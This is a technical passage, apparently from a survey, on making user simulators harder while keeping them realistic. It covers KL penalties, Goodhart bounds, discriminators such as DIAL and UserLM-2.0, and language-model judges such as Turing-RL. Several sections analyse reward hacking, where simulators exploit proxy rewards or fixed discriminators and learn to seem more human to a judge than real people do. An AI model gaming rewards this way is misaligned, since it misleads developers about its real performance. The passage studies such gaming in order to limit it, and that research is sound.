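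Even a fine-tuned model differs from the human population, and hardening can magnify the differences. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* used training data from the non-toxic part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It also removed all conversations with only one user message, which reduced about 3.2 million conversations to 199,249. This filtering makes sense for a simulator meant for long, ordinary conversations, but a reference model trained on the filtered data would probably underestimate how often customers are abusive or give up after one message.

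Fine-tuned models also make mistakes that no customer would make. The same work lists repeating the instructions word for word, repeating earlier messages and slipping into the assistant's role. Some models end the conversation before they have said everything the task requires, which can make any agent fail. The penalty doesn't separate these faults in the reference model from human behavior. If the reference model ends conversations early 5% of the time and the agent always fails as a result, the hardened simulator does so in 21% of conversations at β = 0.5 and 64% at β = 0.2.

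Logs can miss rare customers altogether, so even a reference model that learns from them as well as possible should give some probability to some behavior it hasn't seen. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that optimization can exploit this probability, because a Bayesian imitator is too uncertain to rule out strange behavior completely.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a substantial probability only if it is confident that the person would take it, and otherwise asks for help. The paper proves that, with a suitable setting, penalizing distance from this imitator is at least as strict as penalizing distance from the person it imitates. The drawback is that a human may have to remain available to help. In user simulators, this caution could also remove abuse that real customers show once in a thousand conversations, because the model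 has few examples of it.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually calculate the KL divergence token by token. Kwa and colleagues note that the divergence between whole sequences is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The agent's replies add nothing to this sum, because the same agent answers both the simulator and the reference model. Penalizing the simulator for the sum over all its tokens is therefore the same as penalizing it for the divergence between whole conversations.

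A penalty on the average divergence, unlike one on the sum, does not grow when the simulator keeps repeating the same behavior. Suppose the simulator always ignores the request for an order number, while the reference model ignores it 30% of the time. Each time the simulator ignores the request, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.2. Ignoring it eight times gives a sum of 9.6 but an average of 1.2, the same as ignoring it once.

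Small changes in each message can also add up. Suppose a polite customer has a 1% chance of turning rude at each message under the reference model and a 5% chance in the simulator, and then stays rude. The divergence is only 0.04 for each message until the customer turns rude. But after ten messages, 40% of the simulated customers are rude, compared with 10% under the reference model.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a similar argument against penalties on single actions. In one test, a program chooses insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The program gives slightly less insulin each time than the original policy would, so its actions stay close to that policy's, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The researchers propose comparing occupancy measures instead,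 which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there.

Laidlaw and colleagues scored the programs on patients' health, with higher scores being better. The original policy scored −72.6 thousand, and training without a penalty lowered this to −599 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the original policy, while a KL penalty on occupancy measures gave −48.9 thousand. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for conversations with several turns, which user simulators produce. Such a difference is compatible with the result about sums because their action penalty is a weighted average over steps.

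Comparing whole simulated conversations with logged ones can wrongly penalize the simulator as the agent learns. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) notes that matching someone's choices in each situation doesn't necessarily reproduce the same course of events if the other participants change their behavior. A simulated customer could therefore respond to an improved agent exactly as a person would and still have conversations unlike those in the logs.

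### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, D_KL(simulator‖reference), averages over what the simulator does, so it heavily penalizes behavior the reference model rarely produces but often only lightly penalizes leaving behavior out. For example, if the reference model plays a hostile customer 2% of the time, a simulator that never does so but otherwise matches it has a divergence of only about 0.02 nats.

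The opposite direction, D_KL(reference‖simulator), averages over what the reference model does. It is infinite if the simulator gives zero probability to anything the reference model might do, so penalizing it protects the variety of simulated customers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses this direction to keep driving programs close to a model of human drivers.

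This direction would be a poor choice for hardening on its own. At β = 0.5, the optimal simulator would play the impossible customer in 31% of conversations, compared with 0.05% under the usual penalty. The penalty in this direction requires little more than that the simulator keep playing all the other customers, which it would still do. Adding the impossible customer increases the penalty only by taking probability away from them, however rare she is under the reference model.

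Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a divergence in this direction, from the training data to the model, as Korbak and colleagues point out. A fine-tuned model therefore learns to give some probability to everything in the logs, but training penalizes it only slightly for also giving some to things no customer does. Hardening can then make those unrealistic behaviors more likely.

### What a small divergence guarantees

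A small divergence may guarantee very little when the reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues consider heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a divergence as close to zero as desired.

The proof constructs a policy whose reward exceeds a high threshold t with probability c/t. These high rewards add at least about c to the average, but as t grows they become so rare that the policy's divergence from the reference model shrinks toward zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the score, the policy may be no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

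The store's simulator can't fail in this way, because the agent's failure rate can't exceed 100%. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.01 can therefore raise the failure rate by at most about seven percentage points. A developer who rewarded the simulator for every complaint or extra turn, with no upper limit, could lose this protection.

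But limiting the failure rate doesn't ensure that the failures are useful. In a more favorable result, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if the tails are light, the true value has no upper limit, and the errors are independent of it. In hardening, the true value might be the failures that expose a weakness in the agent, and the error would be the failures that no agent could avoid. These aren't independent, because a simulator that plays the impossible customer more often produces more unavoidable failures and fewer that expose a weakness.

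Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found mostly light tails. They also think errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on such scores works. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty gave a higher measured reward than stopping training at the same divergence, but no additional true reward.

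Laidlaw and colleagues don't assume independence. They require only that the measured reward, or proxy, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions of the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. For any policy that stays within what the reference policy sometimes does, they prove that

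gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of p(x)/q(x) over the new policy, minus 1.

In the store, suppose the agent's failure rate correlates at 0.5 with how useful a customer is for training. At β = 0.5, the proxy gain is 0.48 and χ² is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees a gain in usefulness of at least 0.09 standard deviations. At β = 0.2, the lower bound is −0.41, so the harder simulator may still be more useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

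Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. A simulator that plays only the impossible customer has a KL divergence of 9.2, compared with 3.9 for one that plays only hostile customers. Their chi-squared divergences are 9,999 and 49.

In the one language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, however, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty. A larger reward model, standing in for the true reward, scored the policy trained with the chi-squared penalty at 16.94 and the one trained with the KL penalty at 16.81. The original model scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The test used single replies, so it doesn't show how either penalty would perform in a long conversation.

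Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. They instead train a policy for the least favorable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments. In the store, their version of the bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.09 to 0.11 at β = 0.5, but the guaranteed gain is still negative at β = 0.2.

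Both guarantees hold only in situations the reference policy has visited. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that in situations it never visits, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be. Neither team tested a simulated user trained to make an agent fail.

Occupancy measures are also difficult to compare directly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's, and calculate the penalty from its output. Their discriminator learns from the reference policy's behavior, so any faults in that policy carry over to it. A developer with logs of real conversations can train a discriminator on those instead.

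## Discriminators trained on real conversations

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell real users' conversations from simulated ones. The developer trains it on equal numbers of both, each labeled as real or simulated. Given a new conversation, it estimates the probability that the user was real, and the developer turns this estimate into a reward for the simulator. The method comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it.

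### What an ideal discriminator outputs

Let p(x) now be the frequency of behavior x among real users and q(x) its frequency among simulated ones. (In the formulas for the KL penalty, p was the simulator.) D(x) is the discriminator's output. Cross-entropy, the loss that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues use in *DIAL* (2025), charges the discriminator −log D(x) for a real conversation and −log(1 − D(x)) for a simulated one. If half the examples are real, behavior x contributes this much to the average loss:

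L(x) = −½ [ p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) ]

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training can set D(x) separately for every x. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

D*(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

The output is 0.5 if real and simulated users show the behavior equally often. It is higher if the simulator shows it too rarely and lower if the simulator shows it too often.

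The odds D*/(1 − D*) are equal to p/q, so

log( D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) ) = log( p(x) / q(x) )

The average of these log-odds over the simulator's own conversations is Σ q(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is minus the KL divergence of the simulator from real users. Rewarding the simulator with the log-odds therefore penalizes its distance from actual human behavior, and the developer doesn't need to know p or q. If the developer weights the log-odds by β and adds the chance of failure f(x) to the reward, the optimum is p(x) exp(f(x)/β) / Z. This has the same form as the earlier optimum, with the real population in place of the reference model.

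This works only if the discriminator is retrained as the simulator changes. Suppose a developer trains a discriminator to tell real customers from those played by a prompted assistant, which are 98% cooperative, 1.9% terse and 0.1% hostile, and then freezes it. Its log-odds that a customer is real are −0.2 for cooperative customers, 2.2 for terse ones and 3.0 for hostile ones. A simulator trained on this reward gets the most reward by playing only hostile customers, even though nobody has rewarded difficulty. A discriminator retrained on that simulator's output would give hostile customers a 0.02 probability of being real.

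### A real behavior that is too common

Suppose hardening has raised the share of hostile customers from 2% to 40%, and the other two kinds of customer now make up 30% each. A KL penalty with β = 0.2 allows roughly this mix.

| Customers | Real share | Simulated share | Ideal output | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | +0.98 |
| Terse and withholding | 18% | 30% | 0.38 | −0.51 |
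| Hostile | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The simulated hostile customer's messages may be exactly what a real hostile customer would write, but she still gets 0.05 because, in a pool with equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, only one hostile conversation in 21 comes from a person. An ideal discriminator therefore gives even realistic behavior a lower score when simulated users show it more often than real users do, although someone who read only one of these conversations would have no reason to object to it.

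A reward for difficulty makes the behaviors that defeat the agent more common. Once they are more common than among the store's real customers, each further increase lowers the discriminator's output for them. The simulator can't be both harder than the real customers and indistinguishable from them as a population. The weight β only determines how much realism the developer gives up for a given amount of difficulty.

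When the simulator is too easy, however, the two rewards push it in the same direction. For the prompted assistant's mix of customers, an ideal discriminator would output 0.45 for cooperative customers, 0.90 for terse ones and 0.95 for hostile ones. Even without a reward for difficulty, a continually retrained discriminator would raise the agent's failure rate from 10.7% to the real 17%, and would push against any further increase.

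A developer who wants hostile customers to appear more often than they do in real conversations can give both the simulator and the discriminator the type of customer as an input, and train the discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations of each type. A realistic hostile customer then scores 0.5 regardless of how often the simulator plays one, so the developer can choose the frequency while the discriminator still tests the behavior. This requires enough logged conversations with hostile customers to learn from.

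### DIAL scores every message

DIAL stands for Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning. Zhu and colleagues developed it for Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on up to 160,000 real sessions, and then improved it with a discriminator based on a smaller Llama model. The discriminator reads background on the user and both sides of the conversation, and produces an output D_t after each user message t. The reward for a message is the change in the log-odds:

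r_t = log( D_t / (1 − D_t) ) − log( D_(t−1) / (1 − D_(t−1)) )

If the discriminator is ideal and the real and simulated users talk with the same agent, the agent's replies cancel out. The reward for a message is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under real users to its probability under the simulator, given the conversation so far. The reward therefore measures whether the message is plausible in context, and the rewards add up to the log-odds that the whole conversation is real.

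With log-odds, a drop in the discriminator's output also has a larger effect on the reward near zero. A message that lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.2 gets a reward of −1.8, while one that lowers it by the same amount, from 0.41 to 0.01, gets −4.2.

In each round of DIAL, the simulator produces a batch of conversations, and Zhu and colleagues train a new discriminator on real sessions and sessions from only the newest simulator. They find the messages with the lowest rewards, sample eight alternatives for each, and pair a preferred message with a rejected one, keeping only pairs in which the preferred message has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the simulator to make the preferred message more probable relative to the rejected one, using the previous round's simulator as the reference model.

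Zhu and colleagues chose DPO because ordinary reinforcement learning would keep optimizing the simulator against the same discriminator until the simulator found patterns that score well without being realistic. They write that working in rounds "naturally prevents reward hacking". Working in rounds probably limits the problem, but each round still trains the simulator on the preferences of one discriminator, including its errors. The next discriminator can correct these errors only if it learns to detect them.

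The clearest improvement was in vocabulary. Fine-tuning on more sessions had made the simulator more repetitive. The ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs was 0.861 in real sessions, 0.782 for a simulator fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions, and 0.728 for one fine-tuned on 160,000. Three rounds of DIAL raised it to 0.841. The formula for the ideal output explains the improvement, since any phrase the simulator overuses has a higher q than p and gets a low score.

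The simulated users' actions changed much less. A language model labeled each message with actions such as disagreeing with the chatbot or being aggressive toward it, and Zhu and colleagues compared how often simulated and real users took each action. Their measure of mismatch was between 0.168 and 0.188 for three prompted models, 0.1388 for the fine-tuned simulator and 0.1382 after three rounds, so most of the reduction came from fine-tuning on real sessions.

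### How far DIAL's discriminators were from guessing

If a discriminator can't tell real users from simulated ones, its accuracy is 50%. Zhu and colleagues report that DIAL reduced accuracy sharply, but new discriminators trained on the simulators from the first two rounds were still right 76.5% and 74.0% of the time overall. Their accuracy was close to chance after the user's first message, at 53% and 54%, but rose as the conversation continued, to 70% and 67% after the fifth message and 87% and 90% after the twenty-fifth.

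The highest accuracy any discriminator can reach is

½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For the store's simulator with 40% hostile customers, this limit is 75%, about the same as DIAL's overall figures. If the simulator instead plays hostile customers 4% of the time and scales the others down evenly, the limit is 51%. Accuracy therefore barely rises when a rare kind of customer becomes twice as common, although the ideal output for those customers falls from 0.50 to 0.33. A developer who watches only accuracy could miss how hardening has affected the rarest customers.

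### Do DIAL's users reveal the same failures?

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated users expose the same weaknesses in a chatbot as real users do. They had GPT-5 search the conversations for problems, such as the chatbot ignoring a request or changing the subject too early. In real sessions, 3.02% of the chatbot's messages had a problem. The rate was 0.98% to 2.54% when prompted models played the user, and 3.07% to 3.31% with the fine-tuned simulators. Prompted models hardly ever played users who were aggressive toward the chatbot, and they agreed with it too often.

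A developer choosing between chatbots also needs to know which ones fail more. Zhu and colleagues calculated the correlation between problem rates with simulated and real users across 14 versions of the chatbot. They also calculated the KL divergence between the distributions of problem types in the two sets of conversations.

| Simulator | Correlation of failure rates | Divergence in kinds of failure |
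|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Prompted Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round of DIAL | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

This is good evidence that DIAL helps, but 14 chatbots is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.82, and about 0 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.53. Fine-tuning alone did no better than prompting the same Llama model on either measure, although it produced a more realistic overall problem rate.

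The definition of failure is also uncertain. A human annotator who reviewed 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged, and GPT-5 missed 14% of the problems the annotator found. Because GPT-5 assessed both the real and the simulated sessions, the correlation shows that simulated users lead to GPT-5 judgments similar to those for real users, but these judgments may differ from a person's.

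Zhu and colleagues also used simulation to replicate a live experiment in which a change meant to reduce problems had increased them. Problem rates moved in the same direction in simulation as with real users for two of the three chatbots tested. The paper says all three matched, but the third chatbot's rate rose from 1.78% to 2.13% in simulation and fell from 1.54% to 1.42% with real users, though that fall is small enough to be chance. The comparison used the fine-tuned simulator without DIAL, so it doesn't show what the discriminator added.

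### UserLM-2.0 retrains its discriminator every 25 steps

UserLM-2.0, which *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduced in October 2026, combines a discriminator with ordinary reinforcement learning. The simulator is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers first fine-tuned it on real chats from WildChat and then trained it with GRPO on simulated conversations of up to five user messages. The reward for a conversation is

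reward = quality × ( coverage + naturalness + termination )

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. A conversation with any of these faults therefore receives no reward, however natural it seems. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the user's messages convey, as judged by a language model. Termination adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 if the user ends it too early.

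The discriminator, a classifier with 395 million parameters, scores naturalness. It reads all the user's messages and the intent, the written goal given to the simulator, but not the assistant's replies. The developers left the replies out because the simulated conversations used a different assistant from the one in the logs, and the discriminator could have identified every simulated conversation by that assistant's style. The discriminator's training data contain one real and one simulated conversation for each intent, so the simulator isn't penalized if some goals come up more often in training than in the logs.

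UserLM-2.0's developers retrain its discriminator after every 25 steps of reinforcement learning, because an initial fixed version was easy to exploit. Half of the discriminator's training examples come from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so it compares people with a mix of past and current simulators. DIAL uses conversations from only the newest simulator. Including older conversations makes the log-odds a less exact measure of how far the current simulator is from real people, but it should make it harder for the simulator to return to a fault it had dropped. DIAL's vocabulary measures did oscillate between rounds, as Zhu and colleagues report.

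Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator's output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't reflect how far the simulator has departed from people. About 2% of real customers are hostile. With an ideal discriminator, a hostile customer gets 0 once more than 2% of simulated customers are hostile, and the penalty is the same at 3% as at 40%. The customer who never gives her order number also loses at most one point. If the simulator played her 40% of the time and one in 10,000 real customers behaved like her, a log-odds reward would penalize her by 8.3, compared with 3.0 for a hostile customer played equally often. A large enough reward for the agent's failure could therefore outweigh an all-or-nothing naturalness reward for any behavior, however rare.

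### What UserLM-2.0 gained

The developers tested simulators on 2,000 intents with one to seven parts. A conversation is valid if it passes the quality check, ends explicitly, covers at least 80% of the goal and scores at least 0.5 with any one of three discriminators. The strictest is trained separately for each simulator, another is trained on all the simulators together, and the third, Pangram, is a general detector of AI-written text. All figures in the table are percentages.

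| | Best earlier simulator | UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conversations | 14.1 | 27.8 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Goal covered | 60.7 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Ended explicitly | 66.4 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 100 |
| Passed at least one discriminator | 40.9 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 100 |
| Average score, discriminator for this simulator | 10.7 | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
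| Average score, discriminator for all simulators | 19.0 | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Average score, Pangram | 32.0 | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

UserLM-2.0 produces more than three times as many valid conversations as SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator. About half of this lead came from the developers' own fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from covering the goal and ending the conversation properly, and the naturalness pass rate rose by only 3.6 points.

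Reinforcement learning also made UserLM-2.0 easier to identify for a discriminator trained specifically on it. That discriminator's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4, where 50 would mean it couldn't tell simulated conversations from real ones. The pass rate doesn't reflect this decline, because a conversation needs to fool only one of the three discriminators and Pangram became easier to fool. The discriminator reward still mattered, since validity was only 20.7% without it.

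Some aspects of the conversations became more human. UserLM-2.0 sends messages that only repeat information it has already given 33.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for real users. Messages unrelated to the goal fell from 18.6% before reinforcement learning to 4.3% after it, compared with 6.9% for people. However, the model now uses 59 words to convey each part of the goal, up from 54, while people use 34. A returns agent trained with it would get more text per fact than real customers provide.

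The gap between UserLM-2.0 and real users also depends on how complicated the goal is. When the goal has one part, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations are valid, slightly more than the 88% of real ones. When it has five parts, 37% of UserLM-2.0's conversations are valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

### Persona Policies searches for human-like instructions

Persona Policies, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, leaves the language model that plays the user unchanged and searches for better instructions by evolving a short program that writes personas. Given a task, the program has a language model propose a group of personas together, so that they differ from one another, and mark which behaviors each one shows. The initial behaviors are terseness, skepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The program then expands each persona into detailed instructions and adds them to the simulator's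 prompt.

In every round of the search, the personas talk with a fixed agent. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, scores each conversation using 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length, how often the user pushes back and how much identifying information the user gives early. The forest was trained to distinguish human conversations from those of the default simulator, and the average of its outputs is the human-likeness score.

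Relying on this score alone could lead the search to strange behavior that the random forest has never encountered. Coverage, the score based on the distances between personas and their nearest real users and vice versa, guards against this drift. With the sum of the two average distances as the error, the formula is

coverage = 1 − error / (2 × average distance between real conversations)

with zero as the minimum. The search maximizes a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. The weight of coverage grows as the number of personas per task rises from five to ten.

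One language model reads the best and worst conversations and writes a critique, and another edits the program in response. The search keeps the best program for each combination of human-likeness and coverage, so it retains programs with different strengths. It runs for at most 70 rounds.

The table gives scores for the default simulator, the evolved personas and people. The last column averages the four behavioral scores of the User-Sim Index, from communication style to error reaction.

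| Tasks | Simulated or real users | Human-likeness | Coverage | Behavioral match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Default | 0.11 | 0.05 | 35.1 |
| | Evolved | 0.78 | 0.60 | 76.5 |
| | People | 0.95 | 0.61 | 87.8 |
| Airline and retail | Default | 0.12 | 0.15 | 57.1 |
| | Evolved | 0.57 | 0.66 | 74.5 |
| | People | 0.96 | 0.62 | 93.4 |
| Programming | Default | 0.31 | 0.57 | 41.8 |
| | Evolved | 0.83 | 0.61 | 60.2 |
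| | People | 0.93 | 0.69 | 75.9 |
| Chats from WildChat | Default | 0.07 | 0.00 | 37.3 |
| | Evolved | 0.99 | 0.53 | 49.7 |
| | People | 0.99 | 0.70 | 81.4 |

On WildChat, the evolved personas match people on human-likeness but score far below them on behavior. They scored lower than the default simulator on clarification and information disclosure. This can happen when a discriminator is trained only against the default simulator. Its ideal output is high for any behavior that people sometimes show and the default simulator rarely does, however common that behavior becomes among the evolved personas. A human-likeness of 0.99 therefore shows that the personas differ from the default simulator in humanlike ways, but not that they have the same distribution of behavior as people.

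The personas' coverage is also hard to compare with the human figure. In the airline and retail tasks, the evolved personas scored higher than people, but there were ten personas per task and only three human conversations. A larger set of conversations is generally more likely to include one close to each real user.

The search still worked, though less well, when general-purpose numerical representations of text replaced the 19 features. Human-likeness on the test tasks was 0.70 instead of 0.78. The search also doesn't need to start with difficult behaviors. Starting with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users gave a human-likeness of 0.84 and coverage of 0.70, compared with 0.80 and 0.62 for a contrasting start. This fits the calculation for the store, in which comparison with real customers makes an overly easy simulator less cooperative without any reward for difficulty.

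Some of the evolved instructions tell the customer to leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one question at a time. This customer resembles the store's terse customer. When tested with four deliberately difficult users from τ-Trait, an agent fine-tuned partly on conversations with evolved personas succeeded 17% more often on retail tasks than one trained only with the default simulator. On airline and retail tasks together, the advantage was 8%. Both agents had the same amount of training data.

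### Three discriminators compared

| | DIAL | UserLM-2.0 | Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's input | Both sides of the conversation and background on the user | The user's messages and the intent | 19 features of the user's messages |
| Simulated examples | Newest simulator | Half from the latest 25 steps, half older | Default simulator |
| Retraining | Every round | Every 25 steps | None during the search |
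| Reward | Change in log-odds for each message | 1 or 0 for the conversation | Average output, combined with coverage |
| Real conversations | Up to 160,000 sessions for fine-tuning; 1,600 real and simulated sessions to train each discriminator | 199,249 before division into training and test sets | 495 for airline and retail, 1,449 for programming, 600 for WildChat |

None of the three methods rewards the simulator when the agent fails. Zhu and colleagues count the agent's failures only to evaluate the finished simulator, UserLM-2.0 is rewarded for covering the goal and sounding natural, and Persona Policies rewards resemblance to people. Their results show that discriminators can improve a simulator that is too easy or too repetitive, but not that a discriminator can keep a simulator realistic when another reward pushes it toward difficulty.

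UserLM-2.0 comes closest to such a test, because its reward for covering the goal can conflict with naturalness. A simulator can cover the whole goal by listing everything in its first message, which few people do. Even with regular retraining, UserLM-2.0's score on the strictest discriminator fell. A reward for making the agent fail would probably conflict with naturalness more often, since the simulator could earn it by refusing to give the order number.

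Only DIAL's discriminator can check whether a message fits the agent's last reply. A store could do the same with logs from its own agent, but training the agent would gradually change its style. The discriminator could then recognize simulated conversations by the newer replies, and the simulator would lose reward for something it can't control. The store could reduce the problem by collecting new real conversations after each major update. It could also leave out the agent's replies, but then the discriminator couldn't check whether messages fit them.

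Persona Policies needs the least data, because its discriminator, a random forest with 19 inputs, can learn from a few hundred conversations. But no discriminator can learn much about kinds of customers missing from its real examples. If one in a thousand customers is abusive, there is a 45% chance that a random sample of 800 real conversations, half the size of DIAL's balanced training set, contains none. A hardened simulator may play such customers often, so abuse would appear only in conversations labeled as simulated. The discriminator would then learn to reject every abusive customer, even the realistic ones.

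## Language models as judges of human likeness

Unlike a discriminator trained on a store's logs, a language model may accept an abusive customer as realistic even if the logs contain none, because its training text includes plenty of angry complaints. Developers therefore also use off-the-shelf language models as judges, with written instructions to rate how human the user in a conversation seems. The judge needs no training on the store's conversations, and it can give reasons that a developer can check. It can also be shown the agent's replies without learning to spot simulated conversations by the agent's style, because it isn't trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones.

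The drawback is that the judge's standard comes from its training and instructions, not from the store's customers. An ideal discriminator's output depends on how often real and simulated users show a behavior, and a prompted judge has neither frequency. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* argues that naturalness is a property of a whole corpus, and that a judge can hardly infer it from instructions or a few examples. In the paper's experiment, rewards from judges made the simulator less natural.

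*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges recognize people. In each of 557 pairs of conversations, a human questioner talked to a person in one and a program in the other, and the judge had to pick the conversation with the person. Some programs had a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted, nerdy college student.

| Judge | All pairs | Program without persona | Program with persona |
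|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The human questioners | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, and personas hardly affected its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that both language models recognized every time. Hager and colleagues trained a small classifier on the benchmark's pairs, and it reached 78%, so a few hundred labeled examples were enough to match the best judge.

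The results with personas matter most for hardening, because a hardened simulator is often a language model instructed to behave like a particular kind of person. The judges may do even worse on ordinary customer conversations, since the questioners in this experiment were trying to expose the program. The judges were also newer than the programs they judged, which may have helped them.

### What to ask the judge

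The simplest way to use a judge is to ask it to rate one conversation. Sharma and colleagues do this for their difficult users, and tell the judge that a frustrated, cautious or confused user can still pass. But ratings have no fixed scale. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators on 795 real conversations and found that changing the judge changed the scores and sometimes the order of closely matched simulators. It therefore also runs controls that compare people with people and simulators with simulators. These can reveal, for example, that a judge consistently picks one of two human conversations because of its position rather than its human likeness.

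A developer can instead show the judge a real and a simulated conversation and ask which is real, so that the real one serves as the standard. The Turing test takes this form, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes it as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without being noticed. Comparing conversations can also be easier than rating them. In the experiment by Hager and colleagues, GPTZero correctly classified 77% of single conversations and 89% of pairs.

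But a pair requires a real reply to compare with the simulated one. Suppose the logged agent asked for an order number and the customer gave it. If the agent in training offers a refund instead, the customer's logged reply no longer fits, and the judge can't use it for comparison. Hathidara and colleagues avoid this by making the assistant follow the course of the logged conversation. This is difficult during hardening, because the agent has to be free to make its own mistakes.

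The judge can also decide whether a reply fits a particular user's history. A curt reply is then suspicious if the user has always written long messages, even though other people write curtly. A customer whose earlier conversations are full of insults doesn't lose points for another insult just because such customers are rare. However, many of a store's customers have no earlier conversations, so the judge can't make this comparison for them.

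### Turing-RL

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* combines the last two forms of question. Its method, Turing-RL, trains a model to write a particular person's next message. The model reads the conversation so far, a few of the person's earlier conversations, and a short persona that another model has written from them. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, gets the history, the conversation and two candidate messages in random order, one from the person and one from the model. It returns a score s from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the person definitely wrote the real message, 4 means that it can't tell, and 7 means that the person definitely wrote the generated one. The reward is

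reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 earns 0.5, and any score from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap after early experiments in which the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did. But a 5 still earns more than a 4, so the simulator is rewarded for seeming slightly more human than the person. Capping the reward at a score of 4 would remove this incentive.

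The judge doesn't choose s freely. It gives each message up to one point each for responding to something in the conversation, for having a goal this person might have, and for matching the person's style and length. It then sets four penalties between 0 and 1, for copying, speaking from the wrong role, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. The total is

total = target + goal + style − 0.75 × (sum of the four penalties)

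with zero as the minimum. If the totals differ by less than 0.25, s is 4. If the generated message trails by at least 0.25 but less than 1, s is 3.

In an example from the training data, a chatbot explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The person replied "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real message 2.8 points and the generated one 2.0, so s was 3 and the reward 0.33. The generated message lost most of its points on style, because the judge concluded that this person consistently types in lowercase and often omits question marks.

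The judge picked the right message but gave a wrong reason. Five of the person's seven earlier messages start with a capital letter, and six end with a question mark, so the judge penalized the simulator for habits the person usually has. If errors like this are common, training will teach the simulator the casual typing style that the judge rewards, and the written explanations won't help unless somebody checks them.

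The instructions also list semicolons, dashes, emojis, phrases such as "You're absolutely right" and the abbreviation "'em" as possible signs of a chatbot, unless the person's history or the context justifies them. A developer has to update this list by hand as the simulator develops new habits, whereas a retrained discriminator could learn to detect them.

### Training and results

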